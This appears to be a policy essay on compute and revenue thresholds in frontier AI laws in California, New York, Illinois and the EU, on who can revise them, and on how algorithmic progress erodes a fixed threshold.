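A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

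SB 53 requires very little of frontier developers below the revenue threshold. Wiener told the hearing that they would still have to disclose "basic high level safety details", but the seven items the statute lists are the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A startup with a model above 10^26 doesn't have to publish whether it did any testing, including for help with biological weapons. If it publishes no report at all, the state would need some other law to penalize it, because SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

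The upper tier has a different gap, because its publication duties apply only to a large frontier developer's frontier models. A company with several models above 10^26 can release one below that threshold, however capable, without a transparency report. Only the whistleblower rules extend to dangers from any foundation model, so a safety employee can report a problem with a model below the threshold if the employer has also trained one above it.

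### From $100 million to $500 million

When Wiener turned SB 53 into a frontier AI bill in July 2025, it defined a large developer by 10^26 operations, with no dollar figure, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Later that month, an Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller startups, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. By the September 2 version, summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

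The increase was political. The California State Assembly's September analysis lists it among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Another dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030.

At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, which is 70 percent of annual revenue for a company with $100 million in sales and 14 percent for one with $500 million. Few companies in that range could have paid for such a run out of sales. Startups that trained with investors' money were the most likely to benefit from the $500 million figure.

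A revenue test fixes one problem with SB 1047, whose $100 million cost condition would have exempted more models above 10^26 as computing got cheaper. Revenue doesn't depend on the price of chips. Cheaper computing will bring more small companies over 10^26, but they will be in the lower tier, where the duties are minor.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Another finding gives the aim of not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test goes further, because it also eases the burden on small companies at the frontier.

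### New York and Illinois

New York first measured developers' size by spending. The New York State Senate's March 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had trained a frontier model with over $5 million of compute and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The version that passed in June kept the $100 million total and set its main definition of a frontier model at 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

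Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, after pressure from the technology industry, on terms much closer to California's (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The amendment that settled the final text became law on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). It replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A startup with no sales that had spent $150 million training frontier models would have had the full duties under the June version but has only the basic ones under the final text.

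Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk. The scope tests in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have nearly the same wording as those in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and in SB 53, though the duties differ more.

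| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the upper tier | Over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
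| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The disclosure statement is the closest thing to a license in any of these laws. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement on file. The statement must identify the company's main owners and contacts, and filers must share the cost of running the program. But it is a registration, and neither statute lets the state refuse it because a model is dangerous.

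Illinois also requires audits, which California had dropped. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. However, the auditor checks compliance with the law, including compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could get a clean report.

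The later New York and Illinois statutes both define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. This may partly close the gap that California's wording leaves when two companies each do part of a model's training. Either state could treat the two companies as one developer if they had planned the training together, but this would be harder if the second had just downloaded the first one's model.

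Neither New York's statute nor Illinois's SB 315 repeats California's warning about smaller developers. The findings in the New York State Senate's text do not include it. SB 315 has no findings, though an earlier Illinois bill copied the warning.

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. I think both descriptions fit, because a company that counts as large under one law counts as large under all three, but its deadlines and paperwork vary by state. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thinks the legal definitions may also diverge over time.

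### Other adoptions of 10^26

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* with more than $100 million of compute, whereas SB 1047 required both. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore still qualify if falling prices brought the cost of its compute below $100 million.

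In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing program before release. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the compute threshold for its safety duties to a decree, which also sets it at 10^26.

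### The case for regulating companies

Under the states' laws, coverage depends first on the model and then on the company behind it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes starting with the company. Its sample statute sets an illustrative threshold of $1 billion, covering any developer that spent more than that on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one.

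They argue partly that training compute is becoming a worse sign of ability and harder to define. They add that a law can't easily use dangerous abilities as the trigger instead. Researchers still disagree about how to measure these abilities, and a company has a reason not to look for them if finding one would bring it under regulation.

The paper's more original argument is that some risks don't belong to any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm it could use to build its own powerful models. An insider might sabotage the company's safety systems. Or a developer might own two models, a capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it, that are riskier together than apart. Rules about individual models would miss these risks. The paper compares AI developers to banks, where a failure of process can suddenly make a safe product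 risky, and contrasts them with drug makers, whose pills don't change after they leave the factory.

Regulating the company also avoids the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report at regular intervals on major new abilities they had found in any of their models, and report important decisions in between. SB 53 lets each large developer decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

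Finally, they expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to update the trigger less often. This seems right for the next few years, though a dollar figure also becomes outdated as spending rises.

An obvious way to evade such a law is to divide the spending among several corporations. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as the common-control tests in banking law. The affiliates clause in the state laws applies one of these tools to revenue.

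Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a harder objection, that a small or new company could build a dangerous model. They concede that regulating the leading companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. They think restrictions on using or possessing capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They would still regulate the leading companies, because the newest risks would appear there first, and would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

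That reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the leading companies meet each danger first, which is doubtful in biology. A $1 billion budget test would catch a model like Evo 2 no better than the states' tests do. The reply is stronger for general models, and a spending test catches new companies better than a revenue test does, since a startup can spend billions before it sells anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a possible intermediate step, a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 would bring the whole company's risky activities under the law. SB 53, signed less than three months later, is partly such a law. The frameworks it requires must cover cybersecurity and internal governance, but they apply to the company's frontier models, and most of the reports it requires are still about individual models. A later proposal, discussed in a 2026 Lawfare article, goes further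 toward regulating companies. It would create a self-regulatory organization, under consideration in the federal executive branch, whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

### Michigan's spending test

Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668* (Michigan Legislature, 2025), which Representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, measures compute in dollars rather than operations. It would cover a developer that has trained a foundation model with at least $5 million of compute and, within the past 12 months, has developed one or more models with at least $100 million of compute in total. The bill values compute at the cloud prices in effect when the developer used it. Covered developers would have to publish a safety protocol, report on risks every 90 days and hire an auditor every year. The bill has not become law. It left committee on September 11, 2025, and went to another stage of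 review a week later, according to LegiPlex (2025).

Four invented companies show how much the choice of test matters. The compute costs use Heim and Koessler's price.

| Company | SB 53 | Michigan's bill | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research, including one model of 3 × 10^26 operations ($210 million) | Lower tier | Covered | Covered |
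| Manufacturer with $20 billion in revenue that spends $300 million on AI research, including one model of 1.2 × 10^26 ($84 million) | Upper tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software company with $20 billion in revenue that spends $400 million on AI research, including twenty models of 8 × 10^24 each ($112 million) | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Small company with $50 million in revenue that trains one very efficient model of 5 × 10^24 ($3.5 million) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

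The startup is the most troubling case for the states, because it may be at the frontier and has almost no safety duties. Michigan's approach would cover the software company for making many modest models, which is a weakness. None of the tests covers the small company, the case described in California's finding about future legislation.

### Who was covered, and what was not

No state has published a count of covered companies. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies developing frontier systems at five to ten, which is probably the best estimate for the upper tier when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. From public evidence, outsiders could place only three models above 10^26, and those came from two developers, xAI and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as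 companies that the Illinois law covers, but OpenAI's largest models have no official compute figures. The count should become clearer in 2027, because New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements.

Many famous models were below the threshold, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but revenue alone doesn't make a company a frontier developer, and outsiders knew of no released Meta model above 10^26 when SB 53 took effect. DeepSeek-R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was even further below the threshold. Its base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations under the 6ND formula, not counting reinforcement learning.

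OpenAI's small reasoning models are a more awkward omission. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o1-mini or o3-mini crossed 10^26, although o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. They cite a paper by Microsoft researchers that puts o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters. That figure may be wrong, but if it is right, pre-training would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, more than ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI may well have been a frontier developer because of other models, but SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for either of these if they fell below 10^26.

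## Who may change the number, and how

A model as capable as o3-mini can fall below a compute threshold that would once have covered any model that capable. Most of the main laws and proposals since 2023 include a way to revise the number as the technology changes, but by December 2026 nobody had used one to change a compute threshold.

| Instrument | Who could change the threshold | Who could block the change | What happened |
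|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Secretary of Commerce | President | Commerce kept 10^26; Trump revoked the order |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Government Operations Agency | Board of Frontier Models | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| EU AI Act (2024) | European Commission | European Parliament or Council | Still 10^25 |
| AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | Nobody; it rose with open-weight models | Nobody | Commerce withdrew it |
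| SB 53, July 2025 version | Attorney General | Legislature, by passing a new law | Wiener replaced the clause |
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Governor, by veto | First report due by January 1, 2027 |

### Agencies that could set the number

Executive Order 14110 left the choice almost entirely to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them "as needed on a regular basis". The secretary had to consult other departments, but Congress had no say. The order did not limit how far the secretary could move the number, or require the conditions to involve compute.

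Commerce made little use of this freedom before President Trump revoked the order. An agency can act quickly under an executive order, but it loses that power as soon as a president revokes the order.

SB 1047 would have put a similar power into a statute. The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. If the agency missed the first deadline, the old numbers would have stayed in force until it acted.

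The agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost condition. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, that condition already excluded models trained with less than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought in no new models. The agency could only have narrowed the law, by raising the threshold above 1.4 × 10^26. It had a little more room to widen the law for fine-tuned models, because the 3 × 10^25 operations in that test cost about $21 million, about twice the bill's $10 million minimum.

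### The European Commission's delegated acts

The AI Act comes closer to requiring the European Commission to update the thresholds. Under Article 51(3) of the Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend them "when necessary", so that they reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law that the European Parliament and the Council have passed. Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty to update. But the Commission decides when an update is necessary, so anyone who sued it for failing to act would struggle to prove their case.

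The clause doesn't specify a direction either, so the Commission could defend raising or lowering the threshold. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but better hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare companies that can suddenly afford 10^25 operations. The threshold would also have to rise if "reflect the state of the art" means following the largest models.

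The Commission must consult experts from every member state before it adopts a delegated act. It then notifies the Parliament and the Council, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the act takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, but neither can rewrite the act. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97* explains that the Commission holds its delegated power for renewable five-year periods and that the Parliament or the Council may revoke it at any time.

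At the long-run rate of fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training run grows by about half in three months and slightly more than doubles in six. A delay of three to six months is tolerable because lawmakers have so far moved thresholds, or argued about moving them, by factors of ten.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would mainly shift the burden of proof. It would end the presumption of systemic risk for nearly all of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, but any of them with high-impact capabilities would still belong in the stricter class. Today a provider whose model is above 10^25 must persuade the Commission that the model doesn't belong in that class. With the higher threshold, the Commission would have to show that a model between 10^25 and 10^26 does belong, and it has not yet named a benchmark for doing so.

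The Commission can use the same power to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". It could therefore add test results alongside compute, although the clause doesn't clearly let it drop compute.

### Two years of requests to raise 10^25

France wanted the Commission to use the power before the duties for general-purpose models began. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the French government had asked for a new threshold, new criteria and new indicators by August 2 of that year.

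That July, independent experts who had helped write the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice also called for a higher compute threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Later that month, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states on September 18 and preferred to keep the question separate from its broader effort to simplify EU digital law.

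The governments and the experts may well have had different reasons. A government that wants to protect a local developer cares about which companies the threshold exempts. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might accept a higher threshold so that a small regulator can concentrate on the newest models. The same number would satisfy both for a while, but they would probably disagree about the next one.

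In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year still included a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes a report on an internal note. The same headline lists the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had moved down its list. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April, and no replacement for 10^25 is publicly known.

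The delay has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. A company with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP, far behind the frontier, must comply with the systemic-risk duties or try to rebut the presumption, and it risks a fine if it gets this wrong. The Commission could reduce this burden by accepting rebuttals readily, but it would then be revising the threshold case by case without giving the Parliament or the Council a chance to object.

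### How California went from rulemaking to advice

Wiener's SB 53 at first gave the job to the state's Attorney General. The bill's July 8, 2025 version used 10^26 to define a "large developer" until January 1, 2027. After that date, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). As in SB 1047, the old number would have stayed until a regulation replaced it. The analysis is inconsistent about whether the Attorney General had to update the definition every year or could choose to.

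This power was broader than the one in SB 1047, because the Attorney General could have switched to a test based on a model's capabilities or a developer's money. If the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the legislature with a proposal for dealing with them. But the Attorney General could not bring those developers under the law until the legislature authorized it.

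The Attorney General could have kept up with the largest companies, and could even have lowered the compute threshold if they were reaching dangerous abilities with less training. But the Attorney General could not have responded to a dangerous model from a small company, the case Newsom's veto message had raised. The legislature kept the decision whether to cover small companies for itself, which is understandable because it could affect many more businesses.

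By September the Attorney General's power had been removed. A second analysis, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), attributes both this change and the higher revenue threshold to the opposition's concerns but doesn't elaborate. An annual report from the California Department of Technology, which normally oversees the state's own IT projects, replaced the power.

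The change doesn't fit well with advice that California had commissioned. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study frontier AI. Their June 2025 report, which the committee quotes, urged policymakers to have mechanisms both to update specific numbers and to "change the metrics altogether". An annual report can only recommend such changes.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill, complained that it was based on the size of the developer rather than the risk of the model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build something influential. If they were right, the state needed someone who could respond quickly when such a model appeared, but the September amendments removed the only official who might have done so, even within limits.

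Under the enacted clause, which the California Department of Technology reproduced when it asked for public comments, the department must recommend each year "whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and governments;
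- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it;
- how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

The last two considerations favor keeping training compute in some form over switching to a capability test.

Under the clause, the department also considers whether the definition of a frontier model still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This depends on how models compare with one another, so the threshold would naturally rise as training runs grow. But the committee observes in its explanation that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training becomes more efficient, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the department took the statutory words literally, it could recommend raising the threshold in the same year that smaller models became dangerous.

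The provision that could matter most requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed a bill with a threshold of 10^25, as Anthropic's draft proposes, California's department would have a statutory reason to recommend 10^25 too.

The department accepted comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Any new definition still needs a bill. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after the report. If the long-run trend continues, the largest training run would be five times larger by then.

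New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had no comparable clause, which the California committee counted in SB 53's favor. New York still revised its definitions sooner than anyone else, amending the act nine months after the original vote, but it kept the threshold at 10^26. The Illinois legislature can also change the number by amending its law.

### Tying the threshold to open-weight models

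Some thresholds change through a formula or a comparison, without an official's decision. The best-known American example appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies would have needed a license to send the weights of certain closed models (models whose weights the developer keeps private) to much of the world. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

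The framework exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, even those above 10^26, because a license requirement achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something better for free. When the rule came out, 10^26 was still the effective threshold, because the largest open-weight model with a published training-compute figure was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a developer had later released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and regulators had judged power by compute, the effective threshold would have risen to 3 × 10^26 that day.

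This works well for export controls but would be a strange way to choose which models need safety tests. Publishing a powerful model doesn't make a closed model of the same ability any safer, and may mean there are two dangerous models instead of one. The mechanism also lets whichever company publishes the best model set the threshold, and that company could be foreign. If regulators had compared abilities instead of compute, an efficient Chinese model could have exempted much larger American models from the rule.

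None of this happened. Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of it.

### Tying the threshold to the largest run

A relative threshold rises with the size of the largest training run. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) makes a general case for moving the threshold, because one that is too broad burdens relatively benign models, while the category is meant for a small group that could pose unusually serious risks. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would keep that group small, and Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of newly covered models would hardly grow from year to year.

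Suppose the largest training run starts at 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of Grok 4, and grows fivefold a year for three years. Suppose renting the chips for 10^26 operations costs $70 million at the start, and rental prices fall in line with the 49 percent yearly improvement in chips.

| Years from start | Largest run | Fixed threshold | Cost of reaching it | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | Cost of reaching it |
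|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | $70 million | 5 × 10^25 | $35 million |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | $47 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | $117 million |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 10^26 | $32 million | 1.25 × 10^27 | $394 million |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 10^26 | $21 million | 6.25 × 10^27 | $1.3 billion |

The relative threshold starts out lower, and therefore stricter, than the fixed one, but rises above it after about five months. By the third year, the fixed threshold is 0.16 percent of the compute used in the largest training run, and a company can reach it for $21 million. Reaching the relative threshold costs $1.3 billion, so it applies only to very rich developers.

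The fixed threshold always covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but the relative threshold stops covering it within a year. Even if regulators had found that the first such model could help a novice make a biological weapon, another company could train an equally dangerous model the next year and have no obligations to the state under the relative threshold. If methods had improved in the meantime, the exempt model would be more capable than the first.

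A legislature could address this by letting the threshold rise only after tests had cleared the models that the increase would exempt. The threshold would adjust less automatically, but it would keep the part of a relative threshold that is easiest to defend. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested something similar in 2023.

The rule would also need a trustworthy figure for the largest run. A tenth of the largest run known to Epoch AI is 5 × 10^25, but a tenth of David Sacks's figure for leading models is 10^26, so a developer planning a run of 7 × 10^25 couldn't know whether the law would apply. A regulator would have to collect the figures from the companies and publish a single number, perhaps every January. Developers could then use the number in force when they start training, so a rival's larger run wouldn't change their duties halfway through. Publishing the number would reveal roughly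 how much compute the leading developer had used, but rounding would hide most of the detail.

A single oversized training run could raise the threshold for everyone. Grok 4 is a mild example of such a run, since evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run, or on the median of the five largest, would make it less sensitive to one company's choices.

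A relative threshold, however, works better than a scheduled increase when the largest training runs stop growing. If a law raised the threshold fivefold every year from 10^26, and the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years and cover no runs. A relative threshold would stop rising. This is an advantage because the largest runs have grown irregularly since Grok-3.

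All these mechanisms raise the compute threshold. SB 1047's early performance clause would in effect have lowered it, because the clause covered any model that could match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, even if it used less compute. A formula saves officials from deciding every year, but lawmakers still have to decide at the outset whether the law should cover only the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of ability.

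### Who should decide

The record gives little support to the usual argument for giving the power to an agency, which is speed. Commerce had almost unlimited discretion for fifteen months and did not change the number. The Commission needs at most six months after adopting a delegated act, but 22 months after France's request it had not adopted one. New York's legislature rewrote its definitions in nine months with no special procedure. Legislatures don't usually move that fast, and New York's governor had made the changes a condition of signing. Still, the formal procedure has so far mattered less than whether anyone with the power wanted to use it.

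A deadline for reviewing the threshold might help. SB 1047 required regulations every year, and SB 53 requires a report every year, so California officials would have to defend a decision to leave the number unchanged. The European clause sets no deadline. If the Commission had to publish a reasoned decision each year on whether 10^25 still made sense, it could keep the number but would have to tell developers why.

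Changing the threshold rarely and with notice gives developers legal certainty, which matters more when the number goes down than when it goes up. Lowering it can impose duties on a developer partway through a training run planned under the old rule, whereas raising it releases companies from duties, and few will object to that. An agency could avoid most of the problem by applying a lower number only to runs that start some months after the change.

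The number determines which companies have legal duties, so there is a good democratic argument for leaving it to elected lawmakers. The EU's arrangement seems the best available compromise. The Parliament and the Council have already defined the class of models they want to regulate, the Commission adjusts the number that triggers the presumption, and either elected governments or elected members of Parliament can block a change. California's July 2025 draft was a reasonable alternative, because the Attorney General is elected and the bill reserved the most sensitive extension for the legislature.

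The worry about any agency is regulatory capture, in which the companies it oversees gain too much influence over it. A developer just above the threshold has a strong reason to lobby for a higher number, and the public has little reason to notice. But taking the decision away from an agency doesn't stop the lobbying. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 grew weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. The committee attributed the loss of the Attorney General's power, among other changes, to opposition. In Europe, governments openly pushed for a higher threshold on behalf of their own companies.

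Publicity is probably a better protection than moving the decision to another body. California's Department of Technology may publish every comment it received on the definitions, with the sender's name. If it does, readers of its first report will be able to compare its recommendations with what each company asked for.

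## More ability from less training compute, 2024 to 2026

A fixed threshold can go out of date in two ways. Ordinary models cross it as budgets grow and chips get cheaper, which the 2025 forecasts predicted. Strong models can also stay under it as better methods let developers get more out of each operation. Covering too many models mostly wastes money, but missing strong ones defeats the purpose of the law, and how soon that happens depends on how fast the methods improve.

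### Halving every eight months

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had scored on the same collections of text. Their starting point was a scaling law that splits a model's loss into parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model. The N term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the D term shrinks as it is trained on more tokens. The researchers let N and D count for more each year, as if a 2020 model had more parameters and data than a 2015 model of the same actual size. They fitted the formula to the 231 models to estimate how fast this effect grew.

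They tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later writers usually round to three.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, this trend gives a 22,000-fold saving in training compute, but the data don't directly show a saving of even 10,000-fold. The method can't separate better algorithms from better training text, and it covers only pre-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also attribute 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains to larger models and more data. Scale had been the main driver of progress when governments chose their thresholds in 2023.

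### When an ability that took 10^26 costs 10^25

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for it falls threefold a year. After t years a developer needs 10^26 / 3^t operations, which equals 10^25 when 3^t = 10:

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

So after about 25 months, a company can reach the same ability with 10^25 operations. If rental prices also fall in line with the improvement in chips, the cost drops even faster, from $70 million at Heim and Koessler's prices to about $3 million.

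An ability that first appears at exactly 10^26 falls below the American threshold with the first improvement in training methods. One that first appears in a run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26, stays above the threshold for about 18 months. California could just about keep pace with that decline, since changing its threshold takes an annual report followed by a bill that takes effect a year later. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the same ability would drop below 10^26 in about eight months.

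### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

Later estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) use scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. They estimate how much ability extra compute adds by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation were trained by the same methods. They attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods, which they estimate cut the compute needed for a given level of ability sixfold each year. The estimate varies with the generation used, from fourfold for Llama 2 and fivefold for the first Llama family to twentyfold for Llama 3.1.

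Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, asks the narrower question of how fast the compute needed to match a given ability falls once some model has reached it. This catch-up rate includes what developers gain by copying the leader. It is the rate that matters most for a threshold, because a threshold fails when somebody can match a covered model using less training compute than the threshold.

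Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks and, for each score level, drew a line through the models that had set a new low for training compute. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. Two Alibaba models lend support to this finding. Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later, with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

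Critics replied that the separate lines imply gains of anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, a range wide enough to cast doubt on the method. They also said that developers tune newer models more heavily to the benchmarks. The critic who made these points most forcefully still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, an author of both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, surveyed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Ho warned that this guess might change from one day to the next.

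| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 28 months (15 to 48) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 15 months (7 months to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| Scher | 16-fold to 57-fold | 7 to 10 months |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 3.2-fold a year, close to the old pre-training rate. That estimate is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. I put most weight on a range of threefold to tenfold a year, and would not be surprised by a faster rate for catch-up alone.

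### Whether small developers get the same gains

All these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by removing improvements of the past decade from small models, one at a time and then together. In total, the improvements they tested had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

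They argue that most of the remaining gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's chatbots use. The other was a better split of compute between parameters and data. Even in their small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they account for a 3,360-fold saving since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 operations, the saving over the same period might be only 20-fold.

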